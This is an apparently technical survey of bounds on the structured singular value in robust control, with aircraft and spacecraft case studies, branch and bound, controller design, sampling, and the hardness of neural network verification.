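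The power iteration searches only for perturbations that do not vary with time, so a gap between the computed bounds may come from a failure that the iteration missed and the upper bound correctly allows for. An engineer who suspects that a component varies with time should therefore also simulate time-varying errors before dismissing the gap as conservatism.

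## Numerical tests of the gap

Numerical tests have found much smaller gaps than the theorems allow. Fu reports that Doyle and his colleagues ran many simulations with complex uncertainty and found that the relative error of D-scaling was at most 20%. An upper bound 20% above μ certifies 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the true margin.

Because μ is rarely known, numerical tests of the gap compare the upper bound with the best lower bound. Mushtaq and colleagues list three reasons why the two may differ. The best D-scaling bound may be greater than μ, the solver may have stopped before it reached the best D, or the power iteration may have missed the smallest destabilizing perturbation. If the ratio of the bounds is close to 1, both are close to μ for that matrix, but a large ratio means that at least one of them is far from μ, without showing which.

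### Complex uncertainty

Packard, Fan and Doyle (1988) introduced the power iteration in *A power method for the structured singular value*, drawing on extensive numerical experience with it. From this experience and that of the commercial software's developers, Packard and Doyle later concluded that the algorithm works well in practice. They noted that universities and industry had used versions of it very widely. They could modify it so that it always reached some local maximum, but this took more computing time. Their summary gives no figure for how often the original version cycled or settled at a value below μ.

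Fu's figure of 20% is just as hard to check, because he cites no experiment for it, but we can compare it with matrices for which μ is known or closely estimated. In Morton and Doyle's example with four complex scalars, the D-scaling bound is 1 and μ is about 0.873. The bound is therefore about 15% too high, which is within Fu's limit even though they designed the matrix to have a gap.

In Packard and Doyle's example with a repeated scalar, the bound can be about 2.41 times μ, far outside Fu's 20% limit. This does not contradict Fu's note, which deals only with full blocks that each appear once, including single scalars. An engineer whose model contains the same uncertain parameter in several places should therefore not rely on the 20% limit.

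### Real and mixed uncertainty

With real parameters, the ratio of the bounds can be misleading. In the actuator-and-sensor loop with two real gain errors, the true μ is 0 at every nonzero frequency, so the ratio is infinite almost everywhere. But the (D,G) bound and μ have the same peak, so the certified margin is exact. The engineer needs the ratio of the peaks, and a test that averages the ratio over all frequencies can make a bound look useless even when the margin it certifies is exact.

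Results from random matrices are not directly comparable with results from the frequency responses of real systems. In a frequency response, a poor bound at one frequency may not affect the peak over all frequencies, whereas a test that draws single random matrices counts each matrix by itself.

Young and Doyle tested their power iteration for mixed μ on benchmark problems and on several engineering applications, including the control of structures with uncertain natural frequencies. They report that it typically performed very well in convergence, accuracy and computing time. They left out the numbers for lack of space and referred readers to a detailed study they had published with Matthew Newlin in 1991.

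The gap is typically small, but it can be large even for matrices with only two or three rows. In an example by Meinsma and colleagues with one real and two complex unknowns, the (D,G) bound is √3 times μ. With two real unknowns and M = [0, 1; i, 0], the bound is 1 although μ is 0.

### Closing the gap by branch and bound

When the bounds are too far apart, an engineer can use more computing time to narrow the gap. Newlin and Young applied branch and bound to mixed μ for this purpose. The method splits the range of a real parameter in two and computes new bounds for each half. These bounds can be much tighter because each covers only half of the range.

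Suppose a search has found a failure that proves μ ≥ 2, and we want to know whether μ could be more than 1% higher. We set β = 2.02 and consider all perturbations of size up to 1/β. The real parameters fill a box in which each δ lies between −1/β and 1/β. If we can show that the box contains no failure, μ is between 2 and 2.02.

To examine one piece of the box, let Δ_c hold the values of the real parameters at its centre, and write Δ = Δ_c + Δ′. Then

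det(I − MΔ) = det(I − MΔ_c) · det(I − M′Δ′), with M′ = (I − MΔ_c)⁻¹M.

If the first factor is zero, the centre itself is a failure. Otherwise the piece is a new μ problem for the matrix M′, with smaller ranges for the real parameters and the same ranges as before for the complex ones. The method then does one of three things:

- If the upper bound for the new problem proves that the piece contains no failure, it discards the piece.
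- If the lower bound finds a failure in the piece, it raises the lower bound on μ and starts again with a larger β.
- If neither happens, it splits the piece again, usually along the parameter that seems to matter most.

One split can be enough. For M = [0, 1; i, 0] and two real unknowns, (D,G)-scaling certifies only errors smaller than 1, although μ is 0. Suppose that we want to certify errors up to 2. We split the range of δ₁ into the pieces from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. The second piece has its centre at δ₁ = 1 and extends by 1 on either side, while δ₂ still varies by 2 on either side of zero. After we put these widths into the matrix as weights, the new matrix is

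[0, 2; i, 2i],

and its unknowns range from −1 to 1. With P = diag(1.1, 1) and G = diag(0, 2), the left-hand side of the (D,G) inequality at β = 1 becomes diag(−0.1, −0.6). This is negative definite, so the piece contains no failure. Reversing the sign of G does the same for the other piece.

The same split works for every range. If the errors may be as large as r, any P = diag(p, 1) with p between r²/4 and r²/4 + 1/r² gives a certificate, with a suitable G. Splitting the range in two therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0, the true μ. The interval for p becomes very narrow when r is large. At r = 10 it runs from 25 to 25.01, so a solver with limited precision might split the range again.

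If all the unknowns are real and the box contains no failure, branch and bound eventually succeeds. Even the plain singular-value test succeeds on a small enough piece, because the half-width of the piece times the largest singular value of M′ falls below 1. But M′ is large wherever I − MΔ_c is nearly singular, so the pieces must be very small near a combination of parameters that almost destabilizes the loop. A tighter bound such as (D,G)-scaling can discard much larger pieces there.

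Complex blocks limit what this kind of splitting can achieve. As the pieces shrink, each real parameter approaches a known constant, leaving only the gap of D-scaling for the complex blocks. This gap is zero if the complex part has at most three full blocks. The example by Meinsma and colleagues has two complex scalars beside its real parameter, so enough splits bring its bound as close to μ as we like. Morton and Doyle's example has no real parameter to split. One can also split the range of a complex unknown, but this range is a disc, and covering it takes many more small pieces than covering an interval.

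### When the number of pieces explodes

Splitting the range of each of n real parameters once gives 2ⁿ pieces. The method is practical only if it can discard most of them before it has split every parameter. Whether it can do so depends on how the errors of the bound accumulate.

Max-cut, the problem behind several of the hardness proofs, shows how this can fail. The best division of a triangle cuts two links, but the standard convex relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.25. For a network of t separate triangles, the best division cuts 2t links and the relaxation gives 2.25t. To prove that no division cuts 2t + 1 links, branch and bound has to bring the bound below 2t + 1 in every piece of the search space.

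In any piece that contains a best division, each triangle whose variables are still unsplit contributes 2.25 to the bound, and every other triangle contributes at least 2. With four unsplit triangles the bound is at least 2t + 1, so the method must split at least t − 3 of the triangles. Halving the range of a variable in a triangle halves the number of best divisions that a piece can contain, so the method needs at least 2^(t−3) pieces. That is about 131,000 pieces for 20 triangles (60 variables) and more than 10¹¹ for 40.

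The relaxation is only 12.5% too high, both for one triangle and for the whole network. So a modest gap does not guarantee that branch and bound will close it quickly. We could treat each triangle in this network separately, but that would not work if a few more links connected the triangles. Engineers who need μ to within 20% may never have to split anything, but the computation may grow exponentially if they need it to within 1%.

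### A fluid between two plates

One of the more detailed measurements of the gap comes from the fluid model that Mushtaq and colleagues used for their timings. The model describes plane Couette flow, in which one plate slides over another and drags the fluid between them. This smooth flow can become turbulent. The uncertain block represents how the fluid's own velocity carries disturbances along, and a larger μ means the flow is more prone to turbulence.

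The same velocity acts on all three components of the disturbance, so the same unknown matrix appears three times in Δ. Earlier studies used a MATLAB toolbox that cannot represent a repeated full block, and they treated the three copies as independent. Mushtaq and colleagues computed bounds for both structures at 4,500 pairs of wavenumbers, which describe how quickly the disturbance varies along and across the flow. For each pair they tried 50 frequencies and compared the highest upper bound with the highest lower bound.

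| How the blocks are treated | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap | Pairs with a gap within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent blocks | 0.00003% | 0.46% | 7.09% | 99.8% |
| One block repeated three times | 1.14% | 3.8% | 9.33% | 98.9% |

Much of the repeated block's larger gap in the table comes from how the test was run. For that block, work on the upper bound stopped as soon as it was within 5% of the lower bound, so we would expect an average gap of 3.8% even if further computation could have closed the gap completely. The roughly 50 pairs that never reached the 5% target are more informative. One of them had the gap of 9.33%, and the others averaged 6.5%.

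In the independent case, the gap of up to 7.09% must come from the algorithms, because D-scaling is exact for three full complex blocks and the best upper bound therefore equals μ. Either Osborne's iteration, which only approximates the best D, was too far off, or the power iteration missed the worst perturbation. At the pair with the largest gap, the upper bound had a single peak near zero frequency, while the lower bound had two peaks, one on either side.

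Speed is one reason to accept such errors. Osborne's iteration took roughly half a millisecond per matrix, while the tighter upper bound for the repeated block took about 64 milliseconds, even with the early stop.

### Is the bound exact for a repeated full block?

Mushtaq and colleagues thought that D-scaling might always be exact for a single repeated full block, as it is for a single full block and for a single repeated scalar. In that case the gaps in the second row of the table would also be purely numerical. A small example shows that the bound is not always exact. Let Δ contain two copies of the same 2 × 2 block [p, q; r, s], and let

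```
M =   0  0  0  1
      0  0  0  0
      1  0  0  0
      0  0  0  0
```

Multiplying out gives det(I − MΔ) = 1 − pr, so the loop fails only if pr = 1. The entries p and r are in the same column of the block, so the block's size is at least that column's length, √(|p|² + |r|²). When pr = 1, this length is at least √2. The block with p = r = 1 and q = s = 0 has size exactly √2, so μ = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

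The D-scaling bound is 1, so the certified margin is 1, although the true margin is 1.41. M maps one signal from the first copy to the second without changing its size, and another from the second copy to the first. Weighting the second copy less than the first shrinks the first signal and enlarges the other by the same factor, so no scaling improves on σ̄(M) = 1.

The example extends to n copies of an n × n block. Let M pass one signal in a loop through all the copies, and let each copy multiply it by a different entry in the first column of the block. The loop fails when the product of these n entries is 1, and the column then has length at least √n. So μ = 1/√n, while the D-scaling bound is 1. The ratio of the bound to μ is √n, which is about 1.73 for three copies, as in the fluid model, and grows without limit as n increases.

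The largest ratio Mushtaq and colleagues measured for this structure was about 1.09, so some of the remaining gap in their fluid model could be real. But that gap is far below the largest gap possible for this structure.

### An accurate answer for the wrong structure

A small gap shows only that the bounds are close to μ for the block structure the user chose. In the fluid model, the bounds for independent blocks agree closely and have a prominent peak at one pair of wavenumbers, but this peak disappears when the blocks are repeated. A researcher who looked only at the close agreement would conclude that the flow is most sensitive to disturbances at those wavenumbers, although the peak comes from perturbations that cannot occur.

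Mushtaq and colleagues also computed the bounds at 200 frequencies for a small system with four states, randomly generated matrices and one 2 × 2 block repeated twice. Treating the copies as independent raised both the upper and the lower bound by a factor of about 1.7 at one frequency, and moved the highest peak from negative to positive frequencies. In both models, choosing the wrong structure caused more error than any gap between the bounds.

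### Why tests and theorems disagree

The theorems and constructed examples concern the worst matrix of each size, whereas numerical tests sample only some matrices. If a test draws 1,000 independent random matrices and finds no ratio above 1.2, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the matrices from that distribution exceed 1.2. The ratios of those matrices could be any size above 1.2. The conclusion also applies only to the distribution tested, and matrices from an aircraft's frequency response are not random draws from it.

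For full complex blocks, μ and the D-scaling bound both vary continuously with M, so every matrix close enough to Morton and Doyle's example has nearly the same gap. But a complex 4 × 4 matrix contains 32 real numbers, and a random draw rarely lands close to a given point in so many dimensions. Random sampling can therefore miss large gaps even if they exist at every size. A search that changes the matrix step by step to increase the ratio of the bound to μ would be a more demanding test.

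Tests on models have a different weakness. The 225,000 matrices of the fluid model all come from one set of equations, and neighbouring frequencies and wavenumbers give nearly equal matrices, which is also why the pairs with large gaps were clustered together. Such a test is a careful study of one system, and it is much weaker evidence about other systems than the same number of unrelated matrices would be. Published models are also a selected sample, since researchers have more reason to publish an example on which their method works.

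The number of blocks explains part of the difference. Treil's unbounded ratios need very large matrices, so they do not conflict with small gaps in models with five or ten full complex blocks. With repeated blocks or real parameters, however, the examples above have large gaps with only two or three unknowns. For these problems, the small measured gaps reflect the particular systems tested, and no theorem guarantees that other systems will have small gaps.

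An engineer, however, usually cares more about the system being analyzed than about the average one, and its gap is easy to measure. If the upper bound at the peak is 1.05 times the lower bound, μ is known to within 5% for that model, however large the gap can be on others. If the ratio is 2, small gaps on other models are no reason to believe that the true margin is better than the certified one.

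## How engineers use the bounds

A μ computation gives an analyst a range for the stability margin and an example of a failure. The documentation of MathWorks' *robstab*, a MATLAB function that computes both, works through a small case. A controller regulates an oscillating system whose stiffness k equals 10 to within 40%, and neglected dynamics can change the system's response by up to 50%. The function reports

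```
LowerBound:        1.5961
UpperBound:        1.5993
CriticalFrequency: 4.8628
```

The first two figures bound the margin 1/μ, so the lower one is the guaranteed margin and comes from the upper bound on μ. The software scales all errors so that the user's specified ranges have size 1. The loop therefore stays stable even if both ranges grow by a factor of 1.5961, which for k means errors of about 64% instead of 40%. At a factor of 1.5993, some combination of errors destabilizes the loop. The function returns that combination, and putting it into the model produces an undamped oscillation at about 4.86 radians per second.

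### Certified, refuted or undecided

The whole range in this example lies above 1, which certifies the loop for all the errors that the user specified. If the range ran from 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the returned combination would lie within the specified errors, and the engineer would have to change the controller or show that the combination cannot occur. A range from 0.8 to 1.15 would leave the question undecided, because the certificate would cover only errors up to 80% of the specified size and the only known failure would lie outside the specified errors.

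An analyst can try to resolve an undecided case by running the lower-bound search from more starting points, an option MathWorks offers, or by using branch and bound to tighten the upper bound. Better measurements may also narrow the specified ranges enough for the upper bound to guarantee stability across them. If none of this works, the cautious choice is to treat the loop as unsafe.

The software also estimates which error matters most. In a variant of the example with smaller neglected dynamics, a percentage change in the range of those dynamics affects the margin about four times as much as the same percentage change in the range of k. A better model of the dynamics would therefore help more than a better measurement of k. *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026), which applies μ to power grids with electronic inverters,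 similarly uses the plot of μ against frequency and suggests refining the controller or the model near the frequencies where μ approaches 1.

The two ends of the range are easy to confuse. The MathWorks example enlarges the errors by the upper figure, 1.5993, and describes the result as the maximum tolerable uncertainty. But the loop has a known failure at that size, and the guarantee ends at 1.5961. The difference is only 0.2% here, but with a range from 0.8 to 1.15, the same step would label as tolerable a set of errors about 44% larger than the certified one.

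A single reported value for μ doesn't show whether it is an upper or a lower bound. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) gives μ-values for a drone that must keep flying after actuator faults, and concludes that the drone violates the stability and performance conditions at or near hover. Only a lower bound above 1 proves such a violation. *dkpy* (2025), which describes a Python package for robust control, tests stability with the D-scaling upper bound. A loop that fails this test may still be stable for every allowed error.

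### The Space Shuttle during reentry

*Design Examples Using μ-Synthesis* (Doyle, Lenz and Packard, 1986) studies the Space Shuttle's control system at Mach 0.9, shortly before the shuttle lines up with the runway. Nine aerodynamic coefficients describe how sideslip, aileron and rudder angles produce forces and torques. Near the speed of sound, neither theory nor wind tunnels predict these coefficients well. Engineers had been checking the control system by trial and error, using combinations of coefficients known to cause trouble.

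The study grouped the coefficients into three blocks, one for each angle. The D-scaling bound equals μ for three full complex blocks, so the stability analysis was exact. Adding a performance block brings the total to four. With four blocks the bound is not guaranteed to equal μ, but Doyle and colleagues report that it did in all their cases.

For the existing control law, μ rose above 1 near 1.5 radians per second, so some allowed complex perturbation made the system unstable. This result could be too pessimistic if the coefficients are really fixed real numbers. To check, the researchers ran two programs that searched for real destabilizing errors, and these gave a lower bound on μ comparable to the complex value. They concluded that treating the errors as complex was only slightly conservative. However, the programs let each coefficient vary separately up to size 1, while the original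 blocks limited the combined length of three coefficients to 1. The real search therefore covered combinations up to √3 times as long, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for that conclusion.

They then designed three alternatives:

- A controller that ignored the uncertainty performed slightly better than the existing law when the model was exact, but tiny errors destabilized it.
- A controller designed for the full uncertainty remained stable for all the assumed errors. It gave up a little performance on the exact model and did not quite meet the performance target under every error.
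- A controller designed for a quarter of the uncertainty performed slightly better than the existing law on the exact model and was only slightly less robust than the second design.

Doyle and colleagues did not recommend that the Shuttle adopt any of them. Their model left out the vehicle's flexibility and nonlinear behaviour, and they warned against drawing serious conclusions about the real control system from it. The Honeywell division that validated the Shuttle's control system began using μ alongside its conventional checks.

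### Clearing an aircraft to fly

Before an aircraft flies, its makers must show the authorities that its control law works throughout the permitted range of speeds and loads. European manufacturers usually do this by testing every combination of the extreme values of the uncertain parameters. Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen compared this method with μ for a Harrier jet in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*. They considered seven flight conditions and five uncertain parameters: the centre of gravity, the inertia in pitch and three aerodynamic coefficients.

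The rules require the loop to remain stable even if its gain and phase shift by certain amounts. To express this as a μ problem, Bates and colleagues multiplied the loop by 1.14 + Δ, where Δ is a complex number of magnitude up to 0.54. This factor covers gains from 0.60 to 1.68, or about 4.5 decibels in either direction, and phase shifts of up to about 28 degrees. If μ is below 1 with Δ included as an extra block, the loop has the required margin for every combination of the five parameters.

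At three of the seven conditions, the worst combination included values inside the parameter ranges rather than at their extremes. At 110 knots, on a scale from −1 to 1, the worst inertia was 0.09 and the worst centre of gravity 0.14. The industrial method had put them at −1 and 1 and overestimated the margin. Checking only combinations of extreme values is enough when the matrix M is real and the unknowns are real and separate, but a loop's response at a nonzero frequency is complex, so this guarantee no longer applies. The result does not depend on a tight upper bound, because anyone can check it by putting the worst combination into the model and computing the loop's response.

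Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, analysed a model of a passenger aircraft with four uncertain parameters: the fuel levels in two sets of tanks, the payload and the centre of gravity. These appeared 48, 28, 15 and 4 times in Δ. The bounds on μ were about 40% apart and the upper bound was above 1, so the first analysis was inconclusive and could not certify the aircraft.

The researchers then split the parameter ranges by branch and bound. Once they required a gap below 15% between the bounds, the upper bound fell below 1, which certified stability for every combination of fuel, payload and balance. The initial failure to certify was therefore due entirely to conservatism in the bound. The splitting took little extra computation because the researchers recorded which frequencies they had already certified for each piece and skipped them after splitting it. After a few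 splits, only narrow bands of frequencies remained to be checked.

### Frequencies between the grid points

*Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* shows that using a frequency grid can greatly overestimate the margin. Its example is a mass on a spring with characteristic polynomial s² + cs + 1, where the damping is c = 1 + δ and δ is real. At δ = −1 the damping disappears and the mass oscillates forever at 1 radian per second, so the margin is 1. But when MATLAB computes the bounds at 40 frequencies between 0.1 and 10 radians per second, it reports a guaranteed margin above 5,000. Each bound is correct at its own frequency, but the grid doesn't include 1 radian per second.

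More grid points do not help here unless one of them is exactly 1. When some of the uncertainty is complex, the peak has a nonzero width, so a fine grid can find it. In the same example with 5% of added dynamics, 40 points give a margin of 2.36 and 200 points give about 1.003. Roos and colleagues note that flexible structures often have high, narrow peaks of μ, and a user rarely knows in advance where to look. MathWorks relied on frequency grids until 2016, and acknowledged in *How is it guaranteed that ROBSTAB finds the worst-case stability margin* (2019) that these grids often gave over-optimistic margins for real parameters.

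Its newer method certifies whole intervals of frequencies. For the mass on a spring,

M(iω) = −iω/(1 − ω² + iω),

and the (D,G) inequality with P = 1 and G = g becomes

ω² + 2gω(1 − ω²) < β²[(1 − ω²)² + ω²].

Just below ω = 1, a large negative g makes the left-hand side negative, so the inequality holds even for a very small β and the margin appears very large. At ω = 1, the term with g vanishes and leaves 1 < β². Any certificate that covers this frequency must therefore have β above 1, so it cannot give a margin larger than the true one. With g = 0 and β = 1.01, the inequality holds at every frequency, so this single certificate proves a margin of 0.99.

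In larger models, one choice of D and G rarely covers the whole frequency axis efficiently. Roos and colleagues find D, G and β at one frequency, then raise β slightly for slack. They calculate how far above and below that frequency the inequality still holds with the same D and G. An eigenvalue calculation gives the ends of this interval without a search. The algorithm removes the interval from the frequencies still to be covered and repeats until none remain. The largest β determines the guaranteed margin.

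Engineers can also treat the frequency itself as an uncertain real parameter. Its range must stay fixed while the other errors grow, so they use a variant called skew μ, where only some of the blocks count towards the size of the perturbation. Holland, Young and Zhu, in *Development of a Skew μ Upper Bound*, give an upper bound for skew μ that takes about as long to compute as the one for μ. Treating frequency this way misses no frequency, but it repeats the parameter once for every state of the model, which would be 22 times for the passenger aircraft. Roos and colleagues warn that analysing large models this way usually takes a lot of computation.

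### Designing a controller with the upper bound

So far the controller K has been fixed. In μ-synthesis, the designer looks for the K that makes the peak of μ as small as possible. Since μ itself is hard to compute, the designer minimizes the D-scaling bound over K and D together. The standard method, D–K iteration, alternates between them:

1. With D fixed, find the K that minimizes the peak of the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹. This is an H∞ control problem, and known methods solve it to any desired accuracy.
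2. With K fixed, compute the best D at each frequency, as in the analysis of a finished loop. Fit a filter to these values, then return to the first step.

Apart from errors in fitting the filter, neither step can make the bound worse. Nevertheless, the iteration can stop far from the best controller. Suppose the design has a single free number k, and

M = [0, k; 2 − k, 0],

with two separate complex unknowns. With D = diag(d, 1), the bound is the larger of d|k| and |2 − k|/d. Starting from d = 1, the best k is 1, which gives a bound of 1. For k = 1 the best d is again 1, so the iteration stops. Yet k = 0 gives μ = 0, which means that no perturbation of any size destabilizes the loop.

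The iteration gets stuck at every starting value of d. The best k is 2/(1 + d²), and the best scaling for that k is again d, so the bound stays at 2d/(1 + d²), which is about 0.2 at d = 10. Each step finds a global optimum for one variable, but improving the bound requires changing both at once.

Doyle and colleagues warned in 1986 that the iteration was "not guaranteed" to find the global optimum. Several years later, Packard and Doyle reported that nobody had found a way to use convex optimization to find the controller that minimizes the bound. Toker and Özbay's hardness result for controller design gives little reason to expect a fast method that always finds the best controller for μ itself.

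If D–K iteration stops at a poor local optimum, the resulting controller performs worse than it could, but its certificate is still valid. The designer can check that controller separately with both bounds. If the iteration fails to bring the upper bound below 1, a suitable controller may still exist, so it is worth trying other starting scalings.

### Random sampling

Many engineers skip μ and use Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates the system with randomly chosen parameters. *Evaluation of Ares-I Control System Robustness to Uncertain Aerodynamics and Flex Dynamics*, by Jang, Van Tassell and colleagues, calls this the most common way to assess robustness. They tested NASA's Ares-I rocket with 10,000 random combinations of an aerodynamic force and the frequencies at which the rocket bends. Their μ analysis took longer because they repeatedly moved the centre of the uncertain range and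 recomputed μ to reduce conservatism.

Pramod Khargonekar and Ashok Tikku in 1996, and Roberto Tempo, Er-Wei Bai and Fabrizio Dabbene in 1997, studied how many samples such a test needs. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the parameter combinations fail, weighted by how likely they are. Each random sample then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent samples all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this at or below δ, which here is a probability and not an uncertain parameter, we need

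N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 458.2, so 459 samples are enough. If all of them are stable, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of the combinations fail. For ε = δ = 0.001, the number rises to 6,905. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, and it applies equally well to nonlinear simulations and linear models.

The hardness proofs don't apply to sampling because it can only show that failures are probably rare, whereas μ determines whether any allowed combination fails. If 1% of the combinations fail and a fleet of 500 aircraft follows the assumed distribution, we should expect five of them to be unstable.

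Sampling can also miss failures more easily as the number of parameters grows. Suppose that a system fails only when each of five parameters lies in the top tenth of its range. If the parameters are sampled independently and uniformly, the probability of failure is 1 in 100,000, and 459 samples would find a failure less than half a per cent of the time. The formula is still correct, because this probability is far below its 1% threshold. But if wear pushes all five parameters upwards together, failure is much more likely in service than in the test.

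The samples must also be new. If an engineer adjusts a controller until it passes the same 459 samples, the calculation no longer applies, because the controller now depends on the samples. But a failure found by sampling is as conclusive as one found by a μ lower bound, however the engineer chose the samples.

### Is it reasonable to accept a gap?

The usual defence of a loose upper bound is that it errs on the safe side, so every system that passes a test based on it is stable in the model. Measured gaps are also often small, as the previous section described, so a more accurate calculation might change nothing.

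Errors on the safe side still have disadvantages. When a control law fails its clearance criteria, the authorities restrict where and how the aircraft may fly, so a conservative analysis can lead to unnecessary restrictions. In the Shuttle study, designing for the full uncertainty somewhat reduced performance on the exact model. A designer who works from an inflated μ gives up performance for robustness that the system already has. But the analyst can see the gap between the bounds and do more computation to narrow it only when that would affect the decision. The passenger aircraft needed branch and bound because its bounds lay on both sides of 1, whereas an upper bound of 0.7 would have settled the question even with a gap of 40%.

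Another argument for accepting a gap is that the model is itself approximate. In the Harrier study, the aerodynamic coefficients had ranges of plus or minus 20%, and with such round figures there is little reason to compute μ to within 1%. However, the two kinds of error do not cancel. If the bound is 20% too high, the system can tolerate larger errors in the listed coefficients than the bound indicates, but it may have no margin for an effect that the model omits.

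The actuator-and-sensor loop of the first section shows how serious this can be. With GK = 1/s and two real gain errors, (D,G)-scaling certifies the exact margin of 1. Yet a delay of π/2 (about 1.57) seconds brings the loop to the edge of instability even with no gain error. The certified margin is correct for gain errors but does not account for delays. Treating the errors as complex gives a smaller margin of 0.71 but allows for some phase shift.

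A certificate for a wrong model gives false confidence, whether it rests on a bound or on the exact value of μ, so the problem calls for better models more than for tighter bounds. An engineer can add blocks for neglected dynamics and compare the linear model with a full simulation. Bates and colleagues made this comparison for the Harrier. The two agreed well for small inputs, but less well when the uncertain parameters took random values, because the linear model used the same linear approximation for all of them. Engineers can test for errors of this kind with random samples of the full simulation, but not with bounds on the linear model's μ.

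## Hardness and relaxation limits in neural network verification

Trained neural networks have a robustness margin too. It is also NP-hard to compute, and here too researchers bound it from both sides.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, z. In much work on verification, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

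The verification problem is to decide whether any input from an allowed set leads to a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. It proved, for example, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

For an image classifier, the allowed inputs are usually all images within some distance r of a given image x₀, and an output is forbidden if it changes the classification. The minimal adversarial perturbation r₀ is the size of the smallest change to x₀ that changes its classification. It corresponds to the stability margin 1/μ, which is also the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a failure. A certificate proves that no change smaller than some radius alters the classification, so that radius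 is a lower bound on r₀. A counterexample, or adversarial example, is a specific misclassified input, and its distance from x₀ is an upper bound on r₀. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown".

### A clause as a small network

Katz and colleagues reduce 3-SAT to verification, as Fu did for real μ. Take the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The number of conditions that hold is x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, and a single ReLU converts this count into a yes or no:

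y = 1 − max(0, 1 − [x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃]) = 1 − max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The output y is 0 at (0, 1, 0), the only assignment that violates the clause, and 1 at the other seven. For a formula with m clauses, the network adds m such outputs, and the total is m exactly when every clause holds.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is 1/2, each condition contributes 1/2, each clause has a count of 3/2, and the total is m even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out fractions. For each input, Katz and colleagues compute

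max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, including x = 1/2. They use |x − 1/2| − 1/2 instead, which needs two ReLUs and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues made a slightly different repair in a later version of their paper.

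Sälzer and Lange then simplify the network to one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between input and output. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of |xᵢ − 1/2| over all n variables, minus the sum of max(0, 1 − count) over all clauses. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second is zero only if every clause has a count of at least 1. The output can therefore equal n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. For the single clause above, the network is

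|x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + |x₃ − 1/2| − max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

It uses seven ReLUs, and its output is 3/2 at the seven satisfying assignments and 1/2 at (0, 1, 0).

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if all weights and constants come from a set of three values, one positive, one negative and zero. Their proof uses networks in which some neurons have no ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) extends the proof to networks whose hidden layers contain only ReLUs by replacing each of these neurons with two ReLUs, using the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

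### A short proof of failure

Katz and colleagues argued that verification is in NP because a bad input serves as a short proof of failure. Sälzer and Lange object that an input is a list of real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits those numbers need. They instead propose using a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that their z is positive, as the proof. Once the list is fixed, each ReLU becomes either y = z with z ≥ 0, or y = 0 with z ≤ 0. The whole network is then linear, so a linear program can find a bad input with this pattern or prove that there is none.

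Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because one can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ such patterns. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the extended version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, proves that the problem is in NP for every piecewise linear activation function.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the exact problem for smooth activation functions falls outside the classical complexity classes, and instead studies a version that allows a small numerical error. This version is still hard, even for networks with at most six neurons per layer.

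### Few inputs or few layers

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, which limits how many cases a verifier must check. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so a linear program can check each region. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, there are at most about n^(hd) regions. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, this bound is about 10⁵¹, which is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too large for checking every region to be practical.

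Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method is essentially optimal. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The exponent in the running time must then grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of hidden layers, which rules out a running time of, for example, 2^d times the cube of the network's size.

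Their proof for one hidden layer uses a network whose points come in k colours, and asks whether one can choose a point of each colour so that all the chosen points are linked. This is hard even though only k choices are needed, so the neural network in the reduction may have only k inputs. Each point gets a number, and the value of the input x_c selects a point of colour c. The neural network adds up two kinds of narrow spikes of height 1:

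- For each colour c, there is a spike wherever x_c equals the number of a point of that colour.
- For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two linked points.

No two pairs of numbers may have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. A sum of 6 can then come only from the points 2 and 4. With three colours there are three spikes of each kind to collect, so the output reaches 6 if three suitable points exist. Froese and colleagues show that otherwise the output never exceeds 5, even for inputs between the numbers.

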